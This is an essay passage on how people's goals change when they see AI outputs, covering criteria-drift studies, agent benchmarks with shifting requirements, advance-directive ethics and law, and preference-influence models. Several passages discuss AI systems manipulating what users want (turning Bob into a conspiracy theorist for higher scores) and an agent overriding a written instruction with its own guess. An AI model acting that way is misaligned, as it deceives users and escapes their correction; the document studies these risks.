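People may also revise their standard of success when they see results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. In their study, nine professionals who use AI models at work tried a tool for grading a model's outputs. The model's task was to extract the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. The professionals could write criteria, accept suggested ones, or grade some outputs first.

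Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had a rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most of the names were proper nouns. Another participant could not say whether names taken from hashtags should count until some appeared, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

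Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine their criteria before looking at outputs, but a study of nine people grading tweets can't support a claim that general. Most of the participants also used a task that the researchers supplied, so they may have had no settled view of what a good result was. The study is better evidence that criteria drift happens than of how common it is.

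The two kinds of change also deserve different treatment. Someone who makes a rule about hashtags after never having considered them seems to be completing their goals. The people who relaxed the proper noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what the AI model could manage. If they would have kept the strict rule with a better model, then the model's outputs led them to weaken it.

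*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt. Experts and ordinary users in that study wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs. Afterwards they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, while some of their earlier themes became less common. Formatting is easier to notice on a page than a missing piece of expert advice, so looking at results can teach people what they want and also distract them from it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) still cites criteria drift as a reason for evaluation tools not to demand criteria at the start. That seems right, but discarding the criteria people wrote beforehand would be unwise.

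*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) separates people's verdicts from their priorities. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea was the same both times, though the researchers did not know it would return. Their two ratings of it agreed only moderately (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). A person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before one could be confident that their view had really changed.

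"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for this, because most of the change came from individual scientists' ratings going up or down. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance. The weight scientists gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility in their overall judgments stayed stable. This resembles the Swedish finding that people's reasons about the end of life changed less than their choice of cards. For a spec, it suggests that Ruth's statement that simplicity matters more to her than detail will probably last longer than her verdict on any particular screen.

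The same study shows a risk of relying on one set of answers. The researchers tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored higher, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

### Agents that face changed goals

When Ruth does change her mind, the agent has to notice and stop following the old instruction. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that measures how well agents do this. It turns tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code or querying a database, into conversations in which a simulated user states requirements, replaces some and withdraws others. In a budgeting version, Ruth might ask for a weekly total, switch to a monthly one, request a password and then say she doesn't need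 it. At the end, she would ask for the result without summing up her requirements.

All eight AI models did much worse when the request changed during the conversation than when they received the final request in a single message. The average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a conversation with no changes, and 0.47 for a conversation with just as many turns but with changes, so length alone does not explain the drop. Following outdated instructions does not fully explain it either, because the agents often correctly left out a withdrawn requirement, and in one group of tasks a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place.

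Another benchmark at first seems to show the opposite. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks. The agent received the requirements either all at the start or in stages, building on its earlier work. In a third version, the simulated user also reported failures. Agents succeeded least often when they received all the requirements at the start.

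| Benchmark and how the agent learned the goal | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|
| IntentFlux, one message | 58–64%, depending on the model |
| IntentFlux, conversation with few changes | 29–45% |
| IntentFlux, conversation with many changes | 18–26% |
| Evolving requirements, everything at the start | 40% |
| Evolving requirements, in stages | 52% |
| Evolving requirements, in stages with failure reports | 64% |

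The two results are compatible because the user in the second benchmark only adds requirements and never withdraws them. Adding a requirement later gives the agent a smaller job at each stage, whereas withdrawing one forces it to work out which parts of the conversation still apply. The agents in the second benchmark also got more attempts when they worked in stages, and up to two more per stage when the user reported failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order of information. Adding requirements still carried some risk, since 11.4% of the features that had been working failed at a later check.

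The newer benchmark includes stronger models. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 59% of tasks with the full specification and 72% in stages with failure reports. Newer models might also handle withdrawn goals better than the eight in IntentFlux did.

Neither benchmark can detect whether an agent manufactures a user's goals, because both fix the true final goal before the agent does anything. In IntentFlux, the simulated user's changes follow a script, and the agent's replies can't alter the final goal. The evolving-requirements benchmark lets the agent's progress affect which messages it receives, but not the target. Suppose an agent shows Ruth an attractive screen listing every payment, and this leads her to give up her privacy rule. If Ruth were a real user, we would need to know whether she had learned something or whether any attractive screen would have persuaded her. A benchmark with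 a fixed target would mark the agent wrong for missing the privacy rule. It would also give full marks to an agent whose suggestions would have talked a real user into the target.

This is reasonable for testing whether agents can keep up with instructions, but a test of whether they help people form goals well would have to let the final goal vary with the agent.

### Whether to write the whole spec first

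Kent Beck, who created the software method Extreme Programming, thinks that spec-first work ignores learning. The descriptions he has seen emphasise writing the whole specification before any code, and he calls it bizarre to assume that "you aren't going to learn anything during implementation that would change the specification" (quoted with approval in Fowler's *Fragments*, 2026). On the Feedforward Member Podcast, he said that the idea had excited him at first because it sounded like writing tests before code. He calls AI models genies because they grant what people asked for, not what they wanted. He thinks getting the spec right at the start can work only if nobody learns anything and nothing changes.

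Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who has written for the blog of Amazon's tool Kiro, replies that this is a misconception. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, he agrees that people very rarely know all of a project's requirements in advance and that discovering them is often part of the work. He says that people probably shouldn't write the entire spec first. They should write some of it, have the agent build that, and then make each further change by revising the spec first, rather than editing the code directly.

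They agree about learning and disagree mainly about what spec-first work is. Böckeler found that the term had no settled definition and covered several levels of practice, so both could easily be right about different teams. Beck's criticism applies to someone who approves a long document and lets the agent finish the job, but not to someone who revises the document every afternoon.

The evidence supports Beck's premise that people learn from seeing results. The professionals who graded tweets are the clearest example, and the developers who interrupted as soon as they saw a plan may be another. There is less support for the idea that early specs are usually worthless. In the programming sessions, people rarely reversed their overall goal, and the scientists kept the same priorities even when their verdicts changed. Ruth may keep much of what she writes on the first day, particularly her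 reasons, though the details are more likely to change.

Results on the benchmark of evolving requirements also support working in stages, but they show only that agents build better that way, because the simulated users had nothing to learn.

IntentFlux offers Brooker some support. When a separate program kept an up-to-date list of the user's requirements and gave it to the agent, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47. A maintained spec serves a similar purpose, and relying on the conversation alone seems riskier when people change their minds. But a simple recap of the conversation may work about as well, since the experiment found no clear difference between the recap and the list. Even a perfectly accurate list raised the score only to 0.55, compared with 0.78 for a single message. So even if Ruth revises the spec, an agent that has already read her old instructions may still be influenced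 by them.

Brooker's reply also depends on people revising their specs after seeing the software. That seems optimistic, since most of the ordinary users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed did not read their specs in full.

Brooker says the largest gains in speed come from letting agents run by themselves for long periods, with the spec as a map. But the longer an agent runs alone, the fewer chances Ruth has to look at something and change her mind. She can still revise the spec at the end, but by then she has a finished app in front of her and may find it easier to like it than to ask for something else. Shorter runs would slow the work somewhat but give her more chances to learn.

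Faster feedback, which Fowler recommends, helps with mistakes and gaps, but it doesn't remove the agent's influence over what Ruth comes to want. If every version of the app hides small purchases, she can try ten in a week and learn a lot about buttons and charts without finding out whether she would have preferred to see everything. If two early versions had opposite privacy rules, she would learn more about that preference from them than from the other eight.

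## When a written goal should bind

Anyone who acts on someone's written goal may have to choose between the text and what that person seems to want now. If Ruth changes her mind about her app, she can say so, and everyone will accept the new instruction. A patient with dementia may also want something other than what she once wrote, but no longer be able to weigh the decision. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, and courts have had to decide them.

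### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met a woman with Alzheimer's disease called Margo. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin later asked readers to imagine that, before she became ill, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

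Dworkin thought her doctors should respect the directive. He had set out the main argument in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), where he begins by asking why we let people make decisions that are bad for them. He concludes that autonomy matters mainly because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, which he calls the integrity view. Another answer, that people usually know their own interests best, doesn't explain why we let people smoke when they themselves think they shouldn't, or let a patient give up treatment so that someone else can have it.

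On the integrity view, someone with serious dementia still has a right to good care, but she no longer has a right to make her own decisions, because she has lost the capacity which that right protects. She made her earlier decision while she had that capacity, and it was about how her whole life should go. Dworkin calls the right to have such decisions respected "precedent autonomy."

Dworkin argues that a later wish cancels an earlier decision only if the person was still in charge of his life when he formed the wish. This is his answer to the objection that autonomy protects only what people want now. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs with a clear mind, doctors should give him one. But suppose an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he begs for a transfusion that will appall him when he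 recovers. Dworkin thinks that giving it to him would violate his autonomy. The prospect of regret can't explain the difference, because doctors should treat the clear-headed man even if they know he will regret it tomorrow.

The example supports this conclusion less well than it seems to, because Dworkin's two cases show that regret is not enough to justify withholding treatment, but not that lost capacity is enough without regret. The clear-headed man will regret the treatment but still has his capacity. The deranged man has lost his capacity and will also regret the treatment. Margo has lost her capacity too, but she will never recover to regret anything.

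Dworkin also argued that following the directive would be better for Margo. Graham (2020), in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, explains that this argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in things people enjoy, such as painting. Critical interests are in what people judge to make a life good, and these can be met or unmet without the person noticing. Dworkin thought Margo still had the critical interests she formed before her illness, and that they outweighed her enjoyment.

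### Replies to Dworkin

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that people with dementia are living with disabilities and that others have a moral and legal duty to protect their interests. Dresser also points to the shortcomings of deciding in advance. Films about dementia changed what women in Bonn said they would accept, which is one reason to take those shortcomings seriously.

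The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* discusses a related argument, that a decision today can affect only the patient's present and future. Antibiotics would give Margo more days of painting, while the woman who signed the directive will never learn what happened. Dworkin can reply that people care about many things they will never learn of, such as whether their children do well after they die. This seems right, but it shows only that Margo's earlier wishes still count for something, not that they outweigh years of a life she enjoys.

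Agnieszka Jaworska accepts more of Dworkin's framework, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* she disputes his claims that patients with dementia can't form critical interests and have no capacity for autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to arrange a visit from her family but still think that family matters. Jaworska thinks the woman's present values have authority and others should help her act on them.

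Jaworska's answer for Margo depends on whether Margo values painting or only likes it. She might paint every day in either case, and she may be unable to explain which is true. Jaworska's view gives a clear answer for some patients, but for others it replaces a dispute about principle with one that is very hard to settle by observation.

Most people seem to favor a patient's current wishes over earlier ones, at least when the patient is someone else. *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, by Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, asked 1,445 Americans to imagine a person with Alzheimer's who now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted decades before. If the person had earlier refused treatment for a curable illness but now wanted it, 78% of participants would treat a stranger and 77% would treat their best friend, but only 59% thought they themselves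 should be treated.

The gap may not show that people apply a different principle to themselves. People who imagined themselves as the patient had chosen the earlier refusal minutes before and presumably still agreed with it, whereas the researchers assigned the stranger's refusal at random. The patient who wanted treatment was also always happy, so the survey can't separate respect for her wish from concern for her happiness.

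All sides usually assume that the directive records what Margo once wanted. If she had left a pre-ticked box unchanged, as some patients in the trials of defaults probably did, Dworkin's argument would be weaker, because there might be no judgment about her life for doctors to respect. He could reply that we also respect the careless choices of competent people, but they can notice and reverse those choices, and Margo can't.

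### Limits in English law

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment that is valid and covers the treatment in question takes effect as if the patient had just made it with full capacity. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) describes the case of Brenda Grant, whom a hospital fed by tube for 22 months against her written refusal. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000 to settle the claim.

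The Act also limits these refusals in several ways. The simplest is that a person can withdraw a refusal at any time while they have the capacity to, and need not do it in writing.

A refusal also loses its force if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their fixed decision. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness. It was less clear whether conduct after the person lost capacity could count. Ruck Keene notes that one could read the Act as excluding it, which would give doctors a clear rule but might require them to refuse treatment to someone begging for it. In a 2021 case, *Re PW*, Mr Justice Poole decided that later conduct can count, as can words, but that courts should not strain to find an inconsistency. In an earlier case, another judge said that fleeting statements in favour of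 treatment would not have been enough.

So Dworkin's Witness cannot fully bind himself in England. A woman with severe anorexia had written that if she seemed to act against her directive, nobody should take it as a change of decision. The judge said he would have found this instruction invalid.

Finally, a refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person did not anticipate circumstances that now exist and would have affected the decision. Graham describes a possible example. As many as 15% of patients whom doctors carefully diagnose as awake but unaware turn out to be conscious when researchers scan their brains. Few people who refuse in advance to be treated in a "vegetative state" will have considered that they might still hear their visitors.

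Margo's case would be difficult under these rules. Painting is not clearly inconsistent with refusing antibiotics, though repeatedly pleading to live might be. Her lawyers could argue that she never expected to be happy. If the directive said "even if I seem content," that argument would fail, but her pleas could still count. Ruck Keene warns that treating a patient's later wishes as an unforeseen circumstance comes close to replacing her autonomy with paternalism.

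The Act has no similar rule about the form. Its grounds for finding a refusal invalid all concern what the person did after making it. Ruck Keene suspects a court would find a way to set aside a refusal that a vulnerable person made under pressure, but a ticked box or a leading question is a much weaker influence.

### The Dutch euthanasia ruling

The stakes are higher still in the Netherlands, where a written request can allow a doctor to end a patient's life. Buijsen describes a case in which a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. The case led to two Supreme Court judgments in April 2020. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld a lower court's finding that the doctor had acted with due care.

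According to the court, the request must specifically ask for death in a state of advanced dementia. Doctors should interpret it using both its wording and other signs of what the patient intended. They must also find that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and they have reason to consult two independent physicians instead of the usual one. Even a clear request may fail if the patient's words or behaviour show that her condition is not the one she had in mind.

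These rules permit a doctor to act but don't require it. They would also protect Margo whatever she had written, because she is not suffering. Her earlier wishes therefore have more force under English law, where she is refusing treatment, than under Dutch law, where she would be asking a doctor to kill her.

One part of the ruling is hard to apply. The court said that a patient's behaviour can show that her request no longer fits, but also that a doctor may have reason to give medication beforehand in case she behaves irrationally or unpredictably. If she pulls her arm away, someone has to decide whether this is a sign that she doesn't want to die or a symptom of her illness, and a sedative given too early would prevent the behaviour they need to judge.

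### A specification as a command

A reader can treat a written goal as a command to follow, as evidence of what the writer wants, or as a draft that the writer will revise. English law treats written refusals of medical treatment in the first two ways. Doctors must follow a valid refusal, and Ruck Keene quotes a 2025 judgment under which even an invalid one may count as evidence of the patient's wishes when doctors decide what is in the patient's best interests. Readers of software specs face the same choice, but they can usually still ask the writer questions.

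Treating a spec as a command makes it easier to hold someone to account. If Ruth's app shows her husband every coffee, she can point to the line in the spec that forbids it, and no one has to work out what the agent thought she meant.

A fixed text also helps several agents work together. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose software marks an order as "cancelled" both when the customer cancels and when the time to pay runs out. The shop then decides to call the second kind "expired." If one agent updates the server using the new meaning while another updates the customer's app using the old one, each may do its own job correctly and the shop will still malfunction. Wang and Liu also argue that carrying out a change does not give an agent the authority to accept the remaining risks, so a person or organisation must accept them. They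 have not yet tested their theoretical framework, but the example is convincing.

Most importantly, treating the written goal as a command protects Ruth from an agent that would replace it with its own guess about what she wants. The agent might conclude from other couples' habits that she doesn't really mind sharing her purchases. It could be right, but she can't easily check its reasoning, and it's hard to hold an agent to any instruction if it may depart from the text whenever it infers a better goal. If the text is binding, the agent has to ask her first.

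A spec can bind the agent without binding Ruth. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order a burger. On Dworkin's account, the assistant should follow the later request, since Alice is still in charge of her life. The assistant could reasonably remind her of the earlier one.

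Treating a written spec as a set of commands has the drawback of giving every line the same force, including those that came from the template. An agent that follows Ruth's spec exactly as written will enforce the template's sample savings target as firmly as the grocery figure.

### A specification as evidence

If the agent treats the text as evidence, it can consider how each line came to be written. Suppose Ruth needs a washing machine and tells an agent to find the "lowest price." She might want the cheapest machine or one that will last. Before reading her request, the agent considers both equally likely. It also estimates that 90% of people who want the cheapest machine would write "lowest price."

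The form matters because it affects what people who want a durable machine would write. If it has only a price box, perhaps 60% of them would also write "lowest price," because they have nowhere to say what they mean. On a neutral form, perhaps only 10% would. The table shows the expected answers from 100 people of each kind. The figures are invented, since nobody can observe people's goals directly enough to measure them.

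| | Price box only | Neutral form |
|---|---|---|
| Want the cheapest, write "lowest price" | 90 | 90 |
| Want durability, write "lowest price" | 60 | 10 |
| Chance that the writer wants the cheapest | 90/150 = 0.60 | 90/100 = 0.90 |

The same two words are therefore strong evidence on the neutral form but weak evidence on the price-only form. Suppose Ruth would pay £50 to avoid getting the wrong machine and £10 to avoid another question. If the agent buys the cheapest machine without asking, the expected cost of a mistake is £20 with the price-only form and £5 with the neutral one. Since a question costs her £10, the agent should ask if she used the price-only form and go ahead if she used the neutral one.

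Unlike the command reading, this method has the weakness of relying on starting probabilities that the agent supplies. If the agent had assumed that 10% of people want the cheapest machine, the price-only form would raise that chance only to 0.14. Buying a durable machine would then have an expected cost of about £7, less than the cost of a question, so the agent would, without checking with Ruth, buy her a more expensive machine than she asked for. Two agents with different assumptions could also interpret the same line in opposite ways. So the evidence reading seems better suited to deciding when to ask than when to override what someone wrote.

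It also assumes that Ruth already had a goal. If she has never thought about whether she wants a cheap machine or a durable one, neither answer is true of her, but the calculation will still produce 0.60. More data about her past would not help, because she had no goal for it to reveal. The useful question is then whether the procedure that gave her the goal was fair.

### A specification as a draft

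People learn what they want by seeing results, which is the case for treating a spec as a draft. Kent Beck and Marc Brooker agree on this, whatever they think of spec-first work. A draft also suits goals that the form prompted, because Ruth can try the 10% target for a month and then decide whether she likes it.

But constant revision takes up Ruth's time, and each version gives the agent another chance to influence her. Other people also can't rely on a text that may change tomorrow. Wang and Liu suggest refining a spec progressively, so that it is only as definite as the next piece of work requires, but they present this as a hypothesis. The method also can't help Margo, who has lost the ability to revise.

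The readings can be combined because different ones can apply to different people. The agent can treat the current text as a command on anything it settles and as evidence on anything it leaves open, while Ruth can still treat the whole document as a draft. If the agent thinks a line defeats her purpose, it can tell her and wait, unless waiting would do serious harm. This works only while she is available and reads what the agent sends her.

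### Fair ways of asking

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) propose a "building code" for questions that lead people to construct their preferences. They describe faults in that process and offer guidelines for reducing them. They say the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. Someone predicting whether Ruth will use a savings feature might want to know what she does when she is tired and in a hurry. Someone helping her design the app should give her time and show her the alternatives.

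Two architects can follow the same building code and design different houses, both sound. Similarly, two fair forms could leave Ruth with different savings targets. She would have no complaint about a form unless it hid a consideration she cares about, misled her about the facts, or steered her towards whatever suited the company that wrote it.

However, a code for forms is harder to enforce than a building code. An inspector can see whether a wall is standing, but the obvious way to check a constructed preference is to ask the person whether she is happy with it, and filling in the form may have influenced that answer too.

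### Goals before and after influence

Carroll and colleagues state this problem formally. In their model, a person's state of mind θ at each step determines the score *R*_θ that she gives the AI system's actions. Those actions can change θ, and with it her future scores. No one can say which policy is best without first choosing which of her states to use for scoring.

In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain content. Bob now scores this at −100, but once he has changed, he scores each further dose of the content at +100. If each action counts at the score he gives it at the time, three doses add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him raises the total. If only his final state counts, converting him raises the total after even fewer doses.

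Letting the original Bob decide would protect him, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him from ever being talked out of it. Deferring to people's original goals can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues give another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

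Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a serious problem with each.

| Whose judgment counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views, or lead to a life the person hates |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them develop in better ways |
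| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system unable to do much |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Can still reward clickbait |
| One state of mind chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only doing nothing |

The last rule is one of their own proposals. It permits a policy π only if every possible state of the person would expect it to be at least as good as inaction:

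*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(inaction) for every θ

For Bob, only inaction passes, because his two states disagree completely.

Holding Ruth to her first spec is like letting her initial self decide, while asking her at the end whether she is satisfied is like letting her final self decide. The dispute about Margo has the same form. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people's intuitions may reverse if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Bob's scores could equally describe a man who refuses treatment for a delusion while ill and is grateful for it once well. So we can't tell from the scores alone which influence is legitimate. That depends on how the change came about, for instance whether someone gave the person good reasons or deceived him.

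### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. They treat the way a system asks for someone's preferences as one of the influences. Under their proposal, a system should:

- avoid creating lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals and deeper values
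- leave the person with a result they endorse at the end
- keep changes in their preferences within a limit, both in total and at each step
- avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate
- keep their options open when it is unsure what they want

The rule about beliefs is the easiest to apply to a form. Reading a directive should not make patients' idea of what CPR can do less accurate, and researchers can check this with a knowledge test.

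Endorsement at the end has the same weakness as Carroll's second rule, because a system that changes someone enough can also win their approval. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this, but it measures the distance between what the person comes to want and what they would have wanted under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that the choice of baseline depends on the context. For Ruth's privacy rule, the baseline could be no form, a different form, or a talk with her husband, and each might have led her to a different rule. The limit also counts only the size of a change, so a good argument that transforms her view of money would count more against it than a small deception.

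Reducing conflict between a person's values is also not always good. The lung cancer patient who hopes to see his daughter's wedding but dreads a ventilator could become more consistent by no longer caring about one of them, but that would hardly be an improvement.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their five rules are not uniquely correct, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure most of the quantities in them. Their paper is best read as a list of what a fair procedure should take into account. Researchers can't yet use it to judge whether a particular form passes.

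### Practical safeguards

A spec could show where each clause came from, such as whether Ruth typed it, accepted it from the agent or left it unchanged from the template. In the washing machine example, the agent would then know whether to treat a line as 0.90 or 0.60 evidence. This record would also have helped in a 2012 English case that Ruck Keene describes. A man with motor neurone disease, known as XB, could communicate only by moving his eyes, and others filled in his directive on a form from the internet. The form had a box labelled "valid until," and one of the professionals had entered a date without discussing it with him. The judge established this the day before the directive would have expired, and ruled that the directive had no time limit.

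Nobody seems to have tested such labels on specs or directives. Related experiments suggest that the labels would do little for the writer. Patients who learned about the defaults on their form kept their choices, and warnings did not protect people from biased AI suggestions. Labels seem more likely to help whoever reads the document later.

Better evidence supports asking in a second format to detect a problem. Researchers discovered preference reversals this way, and also found which political opinions people had adopted from a false record. Suppose the agent follows up the price-only form with a neutral question, and Ruth again asks for the lowest price. If the two answers are linked only by what she wants, the chance that she wants the cheapest machine rises from 0.60 to 0.93. If her second answer favours durability instead, it falls to 0.14. A repeated answer is weaker evidence if she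 is only remembering her first one. Researchers have not shown that a second question leads to better directives or software, and asking one about every line would be tiresome, so it makes most sense for the few lines where a mistake would be serious.

XB's case also shows a risk of review dates. English law does not require people to renew a directive, and an expiry date can leave a patient without one when he can no longer write another. A review date should therefore prompt a conversation but leave the document in force if the conversation never happens. The reviewer should also ask the patient the questions again before showing him the document. Research on memory and on how patients' wishes change supports this, but no trial appears to have tested whether scheduled reviews keep directives closer to what patients want.

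The law in England and the Netherlands already takes account of conduct that contradicts a written directive, though that doesn't show that doctors interpret the conduct correctly. In *Re AB*, the 2025 English case, the judge advised doctors to ask relatives and friends whether the patient had done anything that called the directive into question. The existing benchmarks for AI agents test whether they follow changes that users state, not whether they notice that a user's behaviour no longer fits the spec. If Ruth dismisses every savings reminder for two months, an agent should ask her why, because quietly deleting the target would mean guessing at her reason.
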